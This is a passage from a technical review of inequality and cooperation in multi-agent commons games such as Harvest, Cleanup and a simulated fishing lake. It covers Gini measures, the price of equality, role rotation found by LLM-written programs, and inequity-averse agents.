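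$G$ alone is a poor way to rank these outcomes. It is lower for the lake that collapsed in the third month than for the unequal lake that lasted all year. Yet the poorest agents in the lake that lasted got 90 tons, more than even the free-rider got in the one that collapsed.

Learning programs produce the same pattern. Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, trained groups of five agents on a version of the lake where each agent chooses among eight monthly catches from 0 to 50 tons. Agents that learned from their own catch asked for 48 tons on average and emptied the lake in the first month, with an equality score of 0.90. Handing out 100 tons at random to five agents also gives an average score of about 0.90, so random allocation explains practically all of that inequality.

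Agents rewarded for the group's average catch kept fish in the lake for twelve months and caught 113 tons each on average, but their equality score was only 0.70. Their reward depended only on the total catch, so training did not favour an even split. The result also depended on how often the agents explored by choosing at random during training. These agents did so for a tenth of their choices, but when they did so for half, they learned to catch almost nothing.

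### From the Schelling diagram to the Gini index

A Schelling diagram also contains the information needed to calculate how unequal a mixed group will be. In a group with $k$ cooperators, each cooperator has $k-1$ others beside it and gets $C(k-1)$. Each defector has all $k$ beside it and gets $D(k)$. There are only two levels of payoff, so the shortcut for two groups applies. If the defectors are the richer group and $\mu$ is the mean payoff, then

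$$G = \frac{k(N-k)}{N^2}\cdot\frac{D(k)-C(k-1)}{\mu}$$

The next table applies this to the two-month lake used earlier, where cooperators take 10 tons in the first month and defectors 20.

| Cooperators in the group ($k$) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of each cooperator | – | 14 | 18 | 22 | 26 | 30 |
| Payoff of each defector | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 | 36 | – |
| Total | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
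| $G$ | 0 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0 |

In every mixed group, a defector gets 10 tons more than a cooperator. But a cooperator that switched to defecting would gain only 6 tons, because the switch would lower everyone's payoff by 4. The vertical gap between the two curves is this 6-ton gain, so in this game it understates the 10-ton inequality between neighbours.

Harvests can be equal even when every agent is strongly tempted to defect. In this lake each agent does better by defecting, and if they all do, $G$ is 0. Harvests become unequal when some agents cooperate and others don't. As cooperation spreads, the total harvest rises at every step, while $G$ first rises and then falls. A method that makes only some agents cooperate can therefore raise both the total and the inequality. *Gossip Agents* cites a 2020 example in which McKee and colleagues introduced altruistic agents into Harvest.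 The total return rose but equality fell, because the altruists' restraint in effect benefited their selfish neighbours.

How many free-riders a group can withstand depends on the resource. In *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues found that one defector is enough to do severe damage on the open Harvest map, but that it takes more than one when the apples are split between two separate rooms. A lone defector that has stripped one room must find the entrance to the other before it can do more harm. The effect of one cooperator also depends on the type of dilemma. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues placed a language model that spared apples among four that didn't, and it soon gave up its restraint, although in Cleanup the same model kept cleaning for the others to its own disadvantage. One agent's work can be enough to maintain a public good, though it leaves the group unequal, whereas one agent's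 restraint does little to protect a common pool if the others eat what it leaves.

### Twelve learners in one orchard

In their 2017 experiments, Perolat and colleagues let agents learn whether to cooperate, whereas in the Schelling diagrams of later papers, researchers decide which agents cooperate. Most later work on inequality in Harvest builds on the 2017 experiments, which began with a single agent on a small map. The agent learned a nearly optimal strategy and kept its apples growing, so the learning method could handle regrowth when no other agents interfered.

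Perolat and colleagues then placed twelve independently learning agents on a large open map. The group went through three phases, the first of which the researchers call naivety. Until about episode 900, the agents wandered and ate the apples they came across, and apples stayed plentiful throughout each episode. Firing the beam brought the agents no benefit, and they soon stopped using it. Efficiency was close to the highest level it would reach.

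The second phase, tragedy, began at about episode 900. By then the agents had become so good at finding apples that the apples had no time to grow back. Efficiency fell sharply, and at the low point the agents stripped the whole map of apples about 500 steps into the episode.

The third phase, maturity, began at about episode 1,500. The agents learned that when apples were scarce, hitting a rival stopped it from eating apples they could take themselves. At first they fired only when apples were very scarce, but over time they also fired when apples were more abundant. Peace declined steadily, but efficiency and sustainability recovered and ended slightly above their levels before the tragedy.

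The recovery occurs because each hit takes an agent out of play for a while. Fewer agents eat at any one time, so the apples can grow back even if no agent holds back. Perolat and colleagues checked this by repeating the experiment without the beam. The agents then often exhausted the apples before the episode ended, and sustainability remained considerably lower.

Fighting of this kind makes harvests unequal when only some agents fight. Perolat and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams for mixed groups of taggers, which use the beam, and non-taggers. After 500 episodes of training, replacing a tagger with a non-tagger lowered the returns of all the others. After 3,000 episodes, taggers did better than non-taggers in every mix. Once there were more than five non-taggers, each additional one widened the gap by raising the taggers' returns and lowering those of the non-taggers.

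The average return was highest in a group with seven non-taggers. But an agent always did better by tagging, so self-interest leads to a group of twelve taggers. That group has no gap between taggers and non-taggers, but it harvests less than the group with seven non-taggers.

### Territories and entrances

A sole owner has no reason to overharvest, so Perolat and colleagues tested whether an agent would learn to create a private area for itself. They gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. It learned to control a territory by firing at the others, and it moved less than they did but ate more apples. Apples kept growing back inside its territory, while the other eleven agents generally stripped the rest of the map. Those eleven were poorer both because the agent with the beam kept them out of a healthy area and because they ruined the area they had.

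In this experiment the tagger had an ability the others lacked. Perolat and colleagues then tested whether exclusion also produces inequality among agents with the same abilities. They gave all twelve agents the beam and built four new maps based on four regions of apples. Three of the maps have the same apples and differ only in their walls.

| Map | Entrances to each region | Apples | Harvests | Lead of the best early agent |
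|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single entrance | 1 | the same in each region | unequal | passed |
| Single entrance, one rich region | 1 | denser in one region | unequal | lasted |
| Several entrances | 3 | the same in each region | fairly equal | none |
| No inner walls | open on all sides | the same in each region | fairly equal | none |

The easier it was to exclude others, the more unequal the harvests became. An agent can defend a region with one entrance by watching that entrance, but it can't watch three at once. The first agent to learn to defend a region could take most of the apples for a long time.

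For the last column, Perolat and colleagues picked the agent that had done best in the first 1,000 episodes on each map and followed it through the rest of training. The other agents eventually caught up on the map with equal regions and single entrances, but never did on the map with a rich region. This is probably because the map with a rich region has only one best place to hold, whereas slower learners on the other map could learn to hold a region just as good as the leader's.

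Choosing the leader by its early results slightly exaggerates its lead, because some of those results will have been luck, so the lead should shrink somewhat afterwards. This could partly explain why one lead faded, but not why the other lasted.

Exclusion doesn't have to make harvests unequal. Suppose there are twelve agents and four equal regions. If four agents each held one region and the other eight got nothing, $G$ would be 1 − 4/12 = 0.67. With twelve equal regions, each agent could hold one and $G$ would be 0. So the inequality comes from having fewer defensible areas than agents, or areas of different quality. Perolat and colleagues note that territories have also emerged in real fisheries, and that people in a similar laboratory game often cooperated by dividing the resource.

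The Melting Pot suite turned the walled maps into a standard test, Commons Harvest: Closed. According to *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, the solution is for as many agents as possible to capture a room each and fire at anyone who comes out of the corridor. *Melting Pot 2.0* adds that agents learn sustainable harvesting more easily once they have learned to keep others out. It also notes that agents could harvest just as much in total, with less inequality, by taking turns. But an agent that leaves its room has to trust the others to let it back in, and the developers had never seen agents learn to take turns on their own.

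### Which of these findings hold up?

Later experiments confirm the tragedy more clearly than the recovery. *Gossip Agents* recreated Harvest with ten independent learners, using a similar learning method and a time-out beam. Without a reputation system, the average return per agent peaked near 67 early in training and then fell to about 50. The sustainability score, the average time at which agents ate, fell from about 480 to 260. Neither recovered, although training lasted more than 5,000 episodes, well beyond the point where the agents of Perolat and colleagues had begun to recover. Recovery through fighting therefore seems to depend on details such as the map, the number of agents or the length of the time-out.

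*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall for its two baseline methods, whose agents had eaten nearly all the apples by the end of an episode. Equality was high for every method it compared, including those that depleted the orchard, which is consistent with the lake example.

Agents don't always learn to use exclusion well, even on a map that makes it possible. In *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues report that selfish learners had a mean return of 71 on a map with rooms that a single agent can defend and 67 on the open map. Agents trained on a shared reward reached 338 with rooms and 420 on the open map. The beam may explain part of the difference from the 2017 results, because a hit in *SocialJax* sends the target back to a starting point, while a hit in the older game removes it for 25 steps.

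Fighting can destroy more than it saves. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), one type of learner ended with a total return of −1,935 in Commons Harvest. Only the beam can push returns below zero in that version, so these agents were firing at one another as well as harvesting badly.

The link between exclusion and inequality has more support, and it also appears without territories. When *Gossip Agents* let agents share opinions about one another across the whole population, the average return rose above 110 but equality fell below the level without reputation. The paper suggests that an agent with a bad reputation became a target for everyone, spent much of its time out of play and could do little to improve its reputation. Consistent with this, agents that shared opinions across the whole population aimed their beams at rivals with bad reputations more consistently than any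 other agents did. When opinions spread only among nearby agents, most of the gain in return remained and equality did not fall.

### Telling the causes apart

The same $G$ can result from free-riding, exclusion, early luck, unequal ability or a failure to learn. These causes need different remedies, and a researcher can often tell them apart by changing one thing and running the game again.

| Suspected cause | Change to make | Result if the suspicion is right |
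|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Let the restrained agents take as much as the others | The gap closes and the total falls |
| Exclusion | Remove the beam or the walls | The gap closes |
| Early luck | Repeat the training with new random numbers | A different agent leads |
| Unequal ability | Swap the abilities of two agents | The lead moves with the ability |
| Failure to learn | Let the poorest agent play alone | It still harvests little |

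Unequal harvests often have more than one cause. The lone tagger of 2017 benefited from both a special ability and exclusion, and the early leaders on the walled maps from both luck and exclusion. On the maps without defensible regions, agents were just as likely to get lucky, but none could turn an early success into a lasting lead.

Early luck can also become permanent without any fighting. Mathew and Sasidevan (2024), in *Modelling competition for space*, simulated identical agents on a ring of sites. In each round, an agent wins a point if its neighbourhood is no more crowded than it can tolerate. Winners stay where they are, and losers move to a random empty site within a certain distance. For example, agents that tolerate one neighbour out of two can all win if they fill at most two-thirds of the sites, in pairs with a gap between each pair and the next.

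On a more crowded ring, at least one agent must lose in each round. Some agents, no more skilled than the rest, may then win permanently because they started in a good place and never had to move. Mathew and Sasidevan measured the Gini index of the accumulated points and found that it generally fell when agents could see farther. In their model, agents can also move as far as they can see, so the improvement may come from mobility as much as from information.

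Agents can have **unequal ability** to harvest or to fight. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) tested Harvest with agents that earned different rewards per apple or had beams of different reach. A longer beam gave no advantage when all agents cooperated, so the ability to exclude others matters only if agents use it.

The order in which agents harvest can have a similar effect. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), three language models in the role of peasants take money from a shared pool of \$120. A king then sees what they took and may take as much of the rest as he likes. Whatever remains doubles, up to \$120. If the peasants take \$15 each, the king can take only \$15 without shrinking the pool. If they take \$10 each, he can also take the \$15 they left, for a total of \$30 every month, which raises $G$ from 0 to 0.25.

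**Failure to learn** can look like free-riding because in both cases some agents harvest much more than others. In the lake experiments of Bharadwaj and colleagues, one method updated an agent's estimates only when all agents had chosen the same catch. With 200 agents choosing independently, this almost never happened, so the agents learned practically nothing. Their average request was 22 tons, close to the 21 tons expected from picking among the eight options at random. Some asked for a lot and others for little or nothing. They emptied the lake in the first month with an equality score of 0.61, while 200 selfish agents that had learned properly emptied it just as fast with a score of 0.87. The selfish agents' harvests were more equal because they had all learned to ask for a lot.

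A result from *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* also suggests that learning problems cause some of the deprivation in Harvest. One of its control methods only rescales an agent's own reward and uses no information about the other agents. The poorest agent did better with this method than with any other in the comparison, including those that gave agents a concern for others. So before concluding that an agent is poor because others took too much, a researcher should check whether it has learned to harvest.

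## Does a more equal harvest have to be a smaller one?

Many economists would expect a more equal harvest to be smaller. In *Equality and Efficiency*, Okun (1975) called the conflict between the two "inescapable". He compared redistribution to carrying money from the rich to the poor in a leaky bucket, so that the poor gain less than the rich give up.

Blank (2002), in *Can equity and efficiency complement each other?*, lists the four leaks that Okun had in mind. Redistribution costs money to run, and it can lead people to work less, save and invest less, and lose interest in acquiring skills. In American experiments of the 1970s with a negative income tax, which topped up the incomes of poor families, the government spent almost two dollars for each dollar it added to family incomes. Most of the loss arose because the families worked less.

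Blank disputes that the loss is inevitable. In her model, transfers shrink a society's total income only if

$$L_t + L_r + C > G$$

$L_t$ and $L_r$ are the incomes that taxpayers and recipients lose by changing their behaviour, $C$ is the cost of administration, and $G$ here is any benefit the taxpayers get from the transfers, such as less crime. The left side is small if the recipients can't change their behaviour or if the transfers come with conditions on that behaviour. Transfers can raise total income if they work as investments, as when better nutrition for a child leads to higher earnings later.

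Harvesting games have the same kinds of leaks. An agent that gets a fair share whether or not it cleans the river may stop cleaning, and an agent that walks back from the river to take its turn eating does nothing useful on the way.

### The price of equality

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, express such a loss as a share of the best possible total. Applied to equality in a harvesting game, the measure is

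$$\text{price of equality} = \frac{U_{\max} - U_{\text{eq}}}{U_{\max}}$$

$U_{\max}$ is the largest total the group can reach, and $U_{\text{eq}}$ is the largest total it can reach while meeting an equality goal. The goal may be equal returns or maximin, which means making the worst-off agent's return as high as possible. If a group could take 600 tons a year, but at most 540 with equal shares, the price is 10%.

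A more equal harvest can be much smaller. Suppose three small boats can fish a lake side by side and catch 1 ton a day each. Two trawlers can also catch 1 ton a day each, but each needs the whole lake to itself. The total catch is largest, at 3 tons a day, when only the small boats fish. To maximize the worst-off boat's average catch, the group has to give a third of the days to the small boats and a third to each trawler. Every boat then averages a third of a ton a day, and the total falls by 44% to 1.67 tons a day.

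No group of five can do worse than this under maximin, provided that all agents have the same highest possible return and the group can mix any two outcomes, for example by alternating between them. Bertsimas and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, maximin lowers the total return of $N$ agents by at most a fraction $1 - 4N/(N+1)^2$ of its maximum. The limit is 11% for two agents and 67% for ten.

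Requiring equality can't increase the largest total a group could harvest, because a group that only wants the largest total is free to choose an equal outcome. But researchers seldom know that total, so they usually train one group to maximise its harvest and another to meet an equality goal, and take the difference as the harvest lost to equality. If the second group harvests more, the measured loss is negative, which proves that the first group didn't reach the largest possible total.

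### When equality is free

In GovSim, a more equal harvest does not have to be smaller. The lake yields 50 tons a month however the agents divide them, so splitting them into five equal shares does not reduce the group's total.

The same holds for any group of identical agents over a long enough period. They can repeat the plan with the largest total harvest, however unequal its roles are, for as many episodes as there are agents, rotating roles each time. The total stays the same, and every agent ends with the same expected return. Equality can reduce the total only if the agents differ, changing roles reduces the harvest, or the agents change their behavior in response to the sharing.

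Equalizing returns can reduce the total when agents earn different amounts per apple. If one agent earns 2 points per apple and another earns 1, the largest total from 100 apples is 200 points, with the first agent eating them all. For equal returns, the first must eat about 33 apples and the second about 67, which lowers the total to about 133 points, a loss of about 33%.

The time agents lose by changing roles depends on how far they walk and how long shifts last. Suppose a share $c$ of the agents cleans the river at any time, a new crew takes over every $T$ steps, and the walk between river and orchard takes $d$ steps. At each change one crew walks out and another walks back, so the group loses a share $2cd/T$ of its time. With 30% of the agents cleaning, a 5-step walk and 50-step shifts, the loss is 6%. Doubling the shift length halves the loss, but in a 1,000-step episode, ten agents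 can each pass through all ten roles only if shifts last at most 100 steps.

### Two cases where unequal groups harvested more

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) studied groups of five agents in Harvest and Cleanup. They focused on a reward for influencing other agents, but two of their side results are relevant to equality.

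In Harvest, one agent sometimes never learned to collect apples, and the group's total was then very high. With one fewer agent harvesting, the others could more easily keep the apples growing. The time-out beam in the 2017 experiments also helped the apples by reducing the number of agents harvesting.

The lake shows how large this effect can be. Five agents that each ask for 12 tons a month take 60 together and empty the lake in the third month, after harvesting 160 tons in total. If one of them never fishes and the others still ask for 12 each, they take 48 a month and the lake refills every time. They harvest 576 tons over the year, and $G$ rises from 0 to 0.2. Yet five agents that took 9.6 tons each would also harvest 576, with perfect equality. The idle agent makes up for the others' lack of restraint, so the example gives no reason to think that equality itself reduces the harvest.

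Jaques and colleagues discarded every Harvest run in which an agent failed to learn, and report that Hughes and colleagues did the same. They use the total harvest to judge how well a group cooperates, and a training method shouldn't score better because one of its agents failed to learn. The choice is reasonable, but it removes from the published averages a type of run in which the harvest was both unequal and large.

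The second result comes from Cleanup. The researchers rewarded each agent for its own apples plus $\eta$ times everyone else's, and tried values of $\eta$ from 0 to 2, of which 0.85 worked best. Totals rose in both games, but returns were extremely unequal. In Cleanup, no group that scored more than 20 points in total had a positive return for every agent. Twenty points is a low total, since ordinary selfish learners scored 89.

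The training reward explains why some agents clean without eating. At $\eta = 0.85$, giving up one apple raises an agent's training reward if it brings the others at least 1.18 more. A cleaner can therefore earn a high reward without eating anything, and nothing in that reward favours letting it eat. The groups did better than selfish learners, but this does not show that some members had to go without apples. A group whose members took turns cleaning the river might have harvested just as much, but no such group emerged in training.

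### A program for ten agents

*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) compares the two aims directly. A language model writes a Python program, and every agent in the game runs a copy. The program takes the whole map and the agent's number as input, so it can give agents different jobs. After each trial, the model receives the results and revises the program.

A second AI system, Claude Opus 4.6 working as a coding agent, improves this process. This researcher agent can rewrite the first model's instructions, the feedback and ready-made functions that model is given, and the number of revisions. After each change, it tests the resulting program on new random seeds and keeps the change only if the score rises. The score is either efficiency (the total return per step) or the return of the worst-off agent. The researcher agent's instructions were the same in every run except for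 the name of the game and the choice of score.

This version of Cleanup has ten agents and 1,000-step episodes, and each use of the cleaning beam subtracts a point. An efficiency of 3.20 therefore means 3,200 points per episode, or an average of 320 per agent. In the table, the first number in each pair comes from trying to maximize the total score, and the second from trying to maximize the worst-off agent's score. The "prompt only" rows show GEPA, an existing method that rewrites only the instructions.

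| Model that writes the program | Efficiency | Equality | Worst return | Measured price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.20 / 3.16 | 0.55 / 0.98 | −211 / 290 | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.12 / 2.57 | 0.66 / 0.91 | −196 / 179 | 18% |
| Gemma 4 26B (a smaller model) | 0.87 / 1.71 | −1.11 / 0.94 | −371 / 137 | −97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompt only | 1.34 / 1.76 | −0.10 / 0.90 | −149 / 143 | −31% |
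| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompt only | 1.04 / −0.63 | −0.59 / 0.77 | −164 / −147 | 161% |

With Gemini, the worst-off agent gained about 500 points and the group lost 40 out of 3,200. Even that loss may be due to chance, because the figures are averages of two runs, and the two runs that aimed at the total differed by 0.10, more than the 0.04 gap between the aims. With Sonnet, the loss was clearly larger. The Gemma figures come from single runs.

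### Fixed roles and rotating duty

Gemini's best program for maximizing the total gives agents fixed roles. It sets the number of cleaners by the amount of waste, from two when the river is nearly clean to all ten when waste covers more than 35% of it. It always picks the lowest-numbered agents to clean first, so the same few do most of the cleaning and end up worse off. The program's efficiency was 3.25, but its worst-off agent ended at −182.

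The best program for the worst-off agent rotates the agents through ten roles, three for cleaners and seven for gatherers. Every 50 steps, each agent moves on to the next role. Over 1,000 steps, each agent holds every role twice, so it spends 300 steps on cleaning duty. The three cleaning roles are spread out along the river, which shortens the walk for agents coming on duty. Efficiency was 3.19, equality 0.98 and the worst return 296.

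Rotation may have reduced the harvest so little because agents in the fixed-role program also changed roles. The number of cleaners rose and fell with the waste, so agents had to walk back and forth there too.

Sonnet's average efficiency loss of 18% comes from two very different programs. One rotated pairs of cleaners every 50 steps and reached an efficiency of 2.93, 6% below the average for the total aim. Its equality was 0.83 and its worst return was 154. In the other, all ten agents cleaned together once waste passed 22% and went back to eating when it fell below 8%. Its worst return was higher, at 200, but its efficiency must have been about 2.2 to give the reported average, a loss of 29%. Sending every agent to the river at once leaves ripe apples uneaten, which probably explains much of this loss. There was only one run of each kind, so weak coding may also explain some of it.

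All four runs that aimed to help the worst-off agent produced an explicit scheme for sharing the work. Three used rotation, and in the fourth the agents cleaned together. None of the four runs that aimed to raise the total produced such a scheme. The researcher agent devised these schemes itself, since its instructions mentioned assigning roles but never rotating them.

Equal returns don't require equal work. A group could keep fixed cleaners and have the gatherers share apples with them, which would save the walking needed to switch roles. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* scores work separately from returns, on a scale from 0 if one agent does all the work to 1 if everyone does the same amount. Rotation scores high on both, while fixed roles with shared apples would give equal returns but unequal work.

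### When aiming at equality raises the total

Aiming for a more equal harvest lowered the total in three of the table's five comparisons and raised it in two. Both increases came from weaker systems, either the small model or the method that changes only the prompt. Gallego explains the Gemma result by suggesting that the search for a higher total settled on a simple program that the small model could write but that had little room for improvement. The worst-off aim pushed the model toward rotating duties and dividing up the apples, which also raised the total. This explanation is plausible but not established, because each aim was run only once.

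The last row of the table shows the opposite failure. In one of its two runs for the worst-off aim, all the agents ended up cleaning and none ate. Equality was a perfect 1.00, but efficiency was −2.87, a loss of 287 points per agent. The aim didn't reward this outcome, since the worst-off agent would have done far better by standing still. The prompt-only search failed to find anything better. Gemma's first program, before any improvement, was also perfectly equal, but its agents lost 1,000 points each, one for every step.

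Learning agents can get stuck in a similar way when they aim at the total. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) trained groups of seven agents in Cleanup, in episodes of only 100 steps. When all seven pursued the sum of the returns, the group ate about 40 apples. Only two agents learned to harvest, while the rest cleaned or did nothing, and $G$ was close to 0.8. Other groups pursued the sum of the logarithms of the returns, which makes a gain count for more when it goes to a poorer agent. These groups ate about 120 apples and shared them fairly evenly.

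Xu and colleagues blame the shared reward. An agent that receives credit for every apple anyone eats gets much the same reward whatever it does, so it learns little about its own actions and settles into whatever role it first fell into. The logarithmic aim divides the training signal from each agent's apples by that agent's expected return. If one agent expects 10 apples and another 40, an extra apple for the first counts four times as much. This pushes the group to keep exploring as long as any agent is getting few apples.

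The tripled harvest reflects poor training more than equality. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning*, by the same four researchers, compares fairness objectives with newer methods for maximising the total harvest. In Cleanup, the groups trained for fairness collected only minimally more apples than those trained to maximise the total, though their harvests were still more equal. In Harvest, they collected slightly more, again with a lower $G$. Both papers show variation within a training curve, not across repeated runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

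The later paper also found that training became unstable when the aim gave very heavy weight to the poorest agents, and in Cleanup one method's total dropped sharply. This problem is separate from walking and effort. With that weighting, the whole group's progress depended on its slowest learners, so if one of them stopped exploring, the training signal became erratic for everyone.

### Does equality come free when everyone faces the same temptation?

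Gallego also tested Gathering, in which four agents share apples and can temporarily knock one another out of play. The researcher agent aimed only to maximize the total harvest. Efficiency reached 2.49 with Gemini and 2.52 with Sonnet, and equality was 0.98 and 0.96 even though it was not part of the objective. Gallego concludes that equality is a by-product of good coordination when all agents face the same temptation, but that it needs a designed mechanism when some agents make sacrifices for the others.

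Gathering is a weak test of the first half of this rule. Its apples regrow on a fixed timer however many the agents eat, so no agent has to hold back to protect future growth. Agents are tempted to attack rivals, but a program that controls all four has no reason to do that. The successful programs gave each agent the part of the map closest to it, and these parts happened to yield similar numbers of apples. On a map with one rich region, like the one in the 2017 experiments, the same method might well produce unequal harvests.

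The first half is also logically too strong. In GovSim everyone faces the same temptation, but the group reaches the maximum of 600 tons both with equal shares and when four agents cut back to make room for a free-rider, so maximizing the total doesn't favor either outcome. Equal temptation can make equal shares possible without a smaller harvest, but something else has to produce them.

The Harvest results of *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* fit this weaker version. Overharvesting in Harvest does reduce later harvests, and agents that aimed for the highest total learned to limit it. Their harvests were still less equal than those of agents with a fairness aim, which collected at least as much in total. Aiming for the total therefore didn't produce all the equality that was possible without a smaller harvest.

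Equal temptation is not enough if the agents differ in power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* compared an ordinary shared pool with versions where a leader has an advantage over the other agents. Averaged over six language models, results were 29% to 86.7% worse with a leader, depending on the measure (total payoff and how long the pool survived were among them). Unequal power therefore went with a smaller harvest, although the leader's position also changed how much each agent stood to gain by taking more.

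The second half of the rule has better support. In all three sets of Cleanup experiments (Jaques and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Gallego), groups that aimed only at the total had very unequal returns. Changing the training objective alone made returns more equal among Xu and colleagues' learners, so the remedy need not be a hand-coded rota.

### Agents that cannot refuse

One program controls every agent in Gallego's study, so no agent can defect. Gallego points out that this turns the dilemma into a scheduling problem, and that self-interested agents would not necessarily stick to the solutions. The agents cannot change their behaviour in response to sharing, so Blank's $L_t$ and $L_r$ are zero by design. The experiment therefore measures only the losses from organising equality, such as the extra walking, and leaves out the leaks that worried Okun most.

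Under either arrangement, some agents would have a reason not to clean if they could choose. With fixed roles, a cleaner that ends the episode at −211 would do better to stand still and end at zero, so it has no reason to take part. With rotation, every agent gains a lot, since even the worst-off ends with 290 points, but each could gain still more by skipping its own shifts while the others kept working.

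Rotation is thus easier to justify to the agents than fixed roles, but it still needs some way to make them turn up for their shifts. Watching for absentees and punishing them would take time and points, which would reduce the total harvest further. Gallego suggests that future work study groups whose agents run different programs, which could show how large this further loss is.

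## Do agents that dislike unequal harvests cooperate better?

A program that controls every agent can assign cleaning shifts, but agents that decide for themselves need a reason to clean. Inequity aversion, a preference that lowers an agent's utility when its return differs from other agents' returns, could provide one.

People seem to dislike unequal outcomes. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. People typically reject offers that leave them far behind, even though accepting would make them richer. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) describes this evidence, along with experiments in which some people pay to punish free-riders although they can't gain from it later. People everywhere seem to dislike having less than others, and children develop this aversion fairly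 young.

### Envy and guilt in numbers

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, turned the preference into a formula. If $x_i$ is the harvest of agent $i$ in a group of $N$, its utility is

$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_j-x_i,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_i-x_j,0)$$

The first penalty grows as others get further ahead of the agent, and the second grows as the agent gets further ahead of them. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these penalties envy and guilt. Suppose three agents harvest 10, 20 and 60 apples, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$.

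| Harvest | Average shortfall | Average lead | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 0 | 10 − 30 = −20 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 20 − 20 − 2.5 = −2.5 |
| 60 | 0 | 45 | 60 − 22.5 = 37.5 |

If all agents have the same weights and harvest $H$ apples in total, their utilities add up to

$$\sum_i U_i = H\left(1-(\alpha+\beta)\,\frac{N}{N-1}\,G\right)$$

So the group's total utility falls as the Gini index rises. In the example, $G$ is 0.37 and the total utility is 15. A designer could maximise this total directly, but here each agent maximises only its own utility. If the richest agent gave an apple to the poorest, it would lose 1 apple and its guilt penalty would shrink by only 0.75, so it keeps the apple. It would give the apple away only if $\beta$ were above two-thirds. The poorest agent would give up as much as a quarter of an apple to destroy one of the richest agent's apples.

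### How much guilt does a group need?

In the two-month lake used earlier, cooperators take 10 tons in the first month and defectors take 20. Defecting gains an agent 6 tons and puts it 10 tons ahead of every cooperator. If $x$ of the other four agents cooperate, the defector's average lead over the four is $10x/4$ tons, so an agent with guilt but no envy cooperates only if $\beta x$ is greater than 2.4.

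When all the others cooperate, this requires a $\beta$ above 0.6. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) gives the same threshold, $(T-R)/(T-S)$, for a two-person prisoner's dilemma played once. $T$ is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, $R$ the payoff when both cooperate, and $S$ the payoff for cooperating against a defector. In the lake, the threshold is (36 − 30)/(36 − 26) = 0.6.

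Cooperation in a guilty group survives few free-riders. With $\beta = 1$, an agent cooperates only if at least three of the other four do. If one agent is selfish, the four guilty ones keep cooperating and get 26 tons each, while the selfish agent gets 36. If two are selfish, each guilty agent can count on only two others to cooperate, so all of them defect and everyone gets 20. Envy makes cooperation harder to sustain, because agents who show restraint harvest less than the free-riders. If the guilty agents also have $\alpha = 1$, a single selfish agent ends cooperation.

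Fehr and Schmidt reach a similar conclusion about people. The rules of the game determine whether selfish or fair-minded people prevail. A few selfish people can undo cooperation if nobody can punish them, but a few fair-minded people can keep everyone cooperating if they can punish free-riders.

### Comparing harvests at every step

The formula compares final payoffs, while agents in Harvest and Cleanup collect their rewards at different moments over a thousand steps. If an agent compared rewards step by step, it would feel guilty whenever it ate an apple and envious whenever someone else did, even in a perfectly equal group. Hughes and colleagues therefore let each agent compare running totals in which old rewards fade:

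$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here $r_j^t$ is the reward of agent $j$ at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the usual discount factor, and $\lambda$ sets how fast past rewards fade. At each step, an agent learns from its own reward minus the envy and guilt penalties, which are computed from the smoothed rewards. It can see every other agent's smoothed reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, the values in *Fairness over Equality*, an apple counts half as much after six steps and a tenth as much after twenty.

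The penalties apply at every step, so even small weights have a large effect. At those fading rates, an agent already ahead of everyone gets 1 point for its next apple, then guilt penalties that add up to about $9\beta$. If $\beta$ is above roughly 0.11, the penalties exceed the point gained, and the agent does better to stop eating.

The envy weight can be far larger. Hughes and colleagues had their best results with $\beta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 5$. Suppose one of five agents is 10 points ahead of the other four, which are tied. With $\alpha = 5$, each of the four loses 12.5 points per step to envy. Any of them can wipe out the leader's advantage by firing a fine, which takes only 1 point from the agent that fires, so that agent comes out ahead almost immediately. The envy penalty depends only on the gap, so it is the same whether the leader was greedy or lucky.

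### The experiments of 2018

Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in both games, with fines that cost 1 point to impose and 50 to receive.

| | Agents with guilt | Agents with envy |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | large gain in total return, but only if most or all of the group has guilt | no gain |
| Harvest | small gain when all five have guilt | large gain in apples eaten and in sustainability, even with one such agent, but heavy losses to fines |

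In the successful Cleanup groups, guilt led agents to clean the river, but they did not divide the work evenly. Two of the five agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste.

In Harvest, one envious agent could police the whole group, but each fine destroys 51 points, the value of 51 apples. If ten fines saved 500 apples, the group would still lose 10 points overall. Hughes and colleagues call this way of cooperating grossly inefficient and note that people in laboratory games also lose a great deal through punishment.

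They also built three small games in which two agents sit in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button. Agents with guilt used the button to send apples to the other room, even when the apples came out of their own supply. Agents with envy used it to remove apples from a richer neighbour's room, which brought them no apples. Purely selfish agents had no reason to press the button in any game.

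### Why the two games need different preferences

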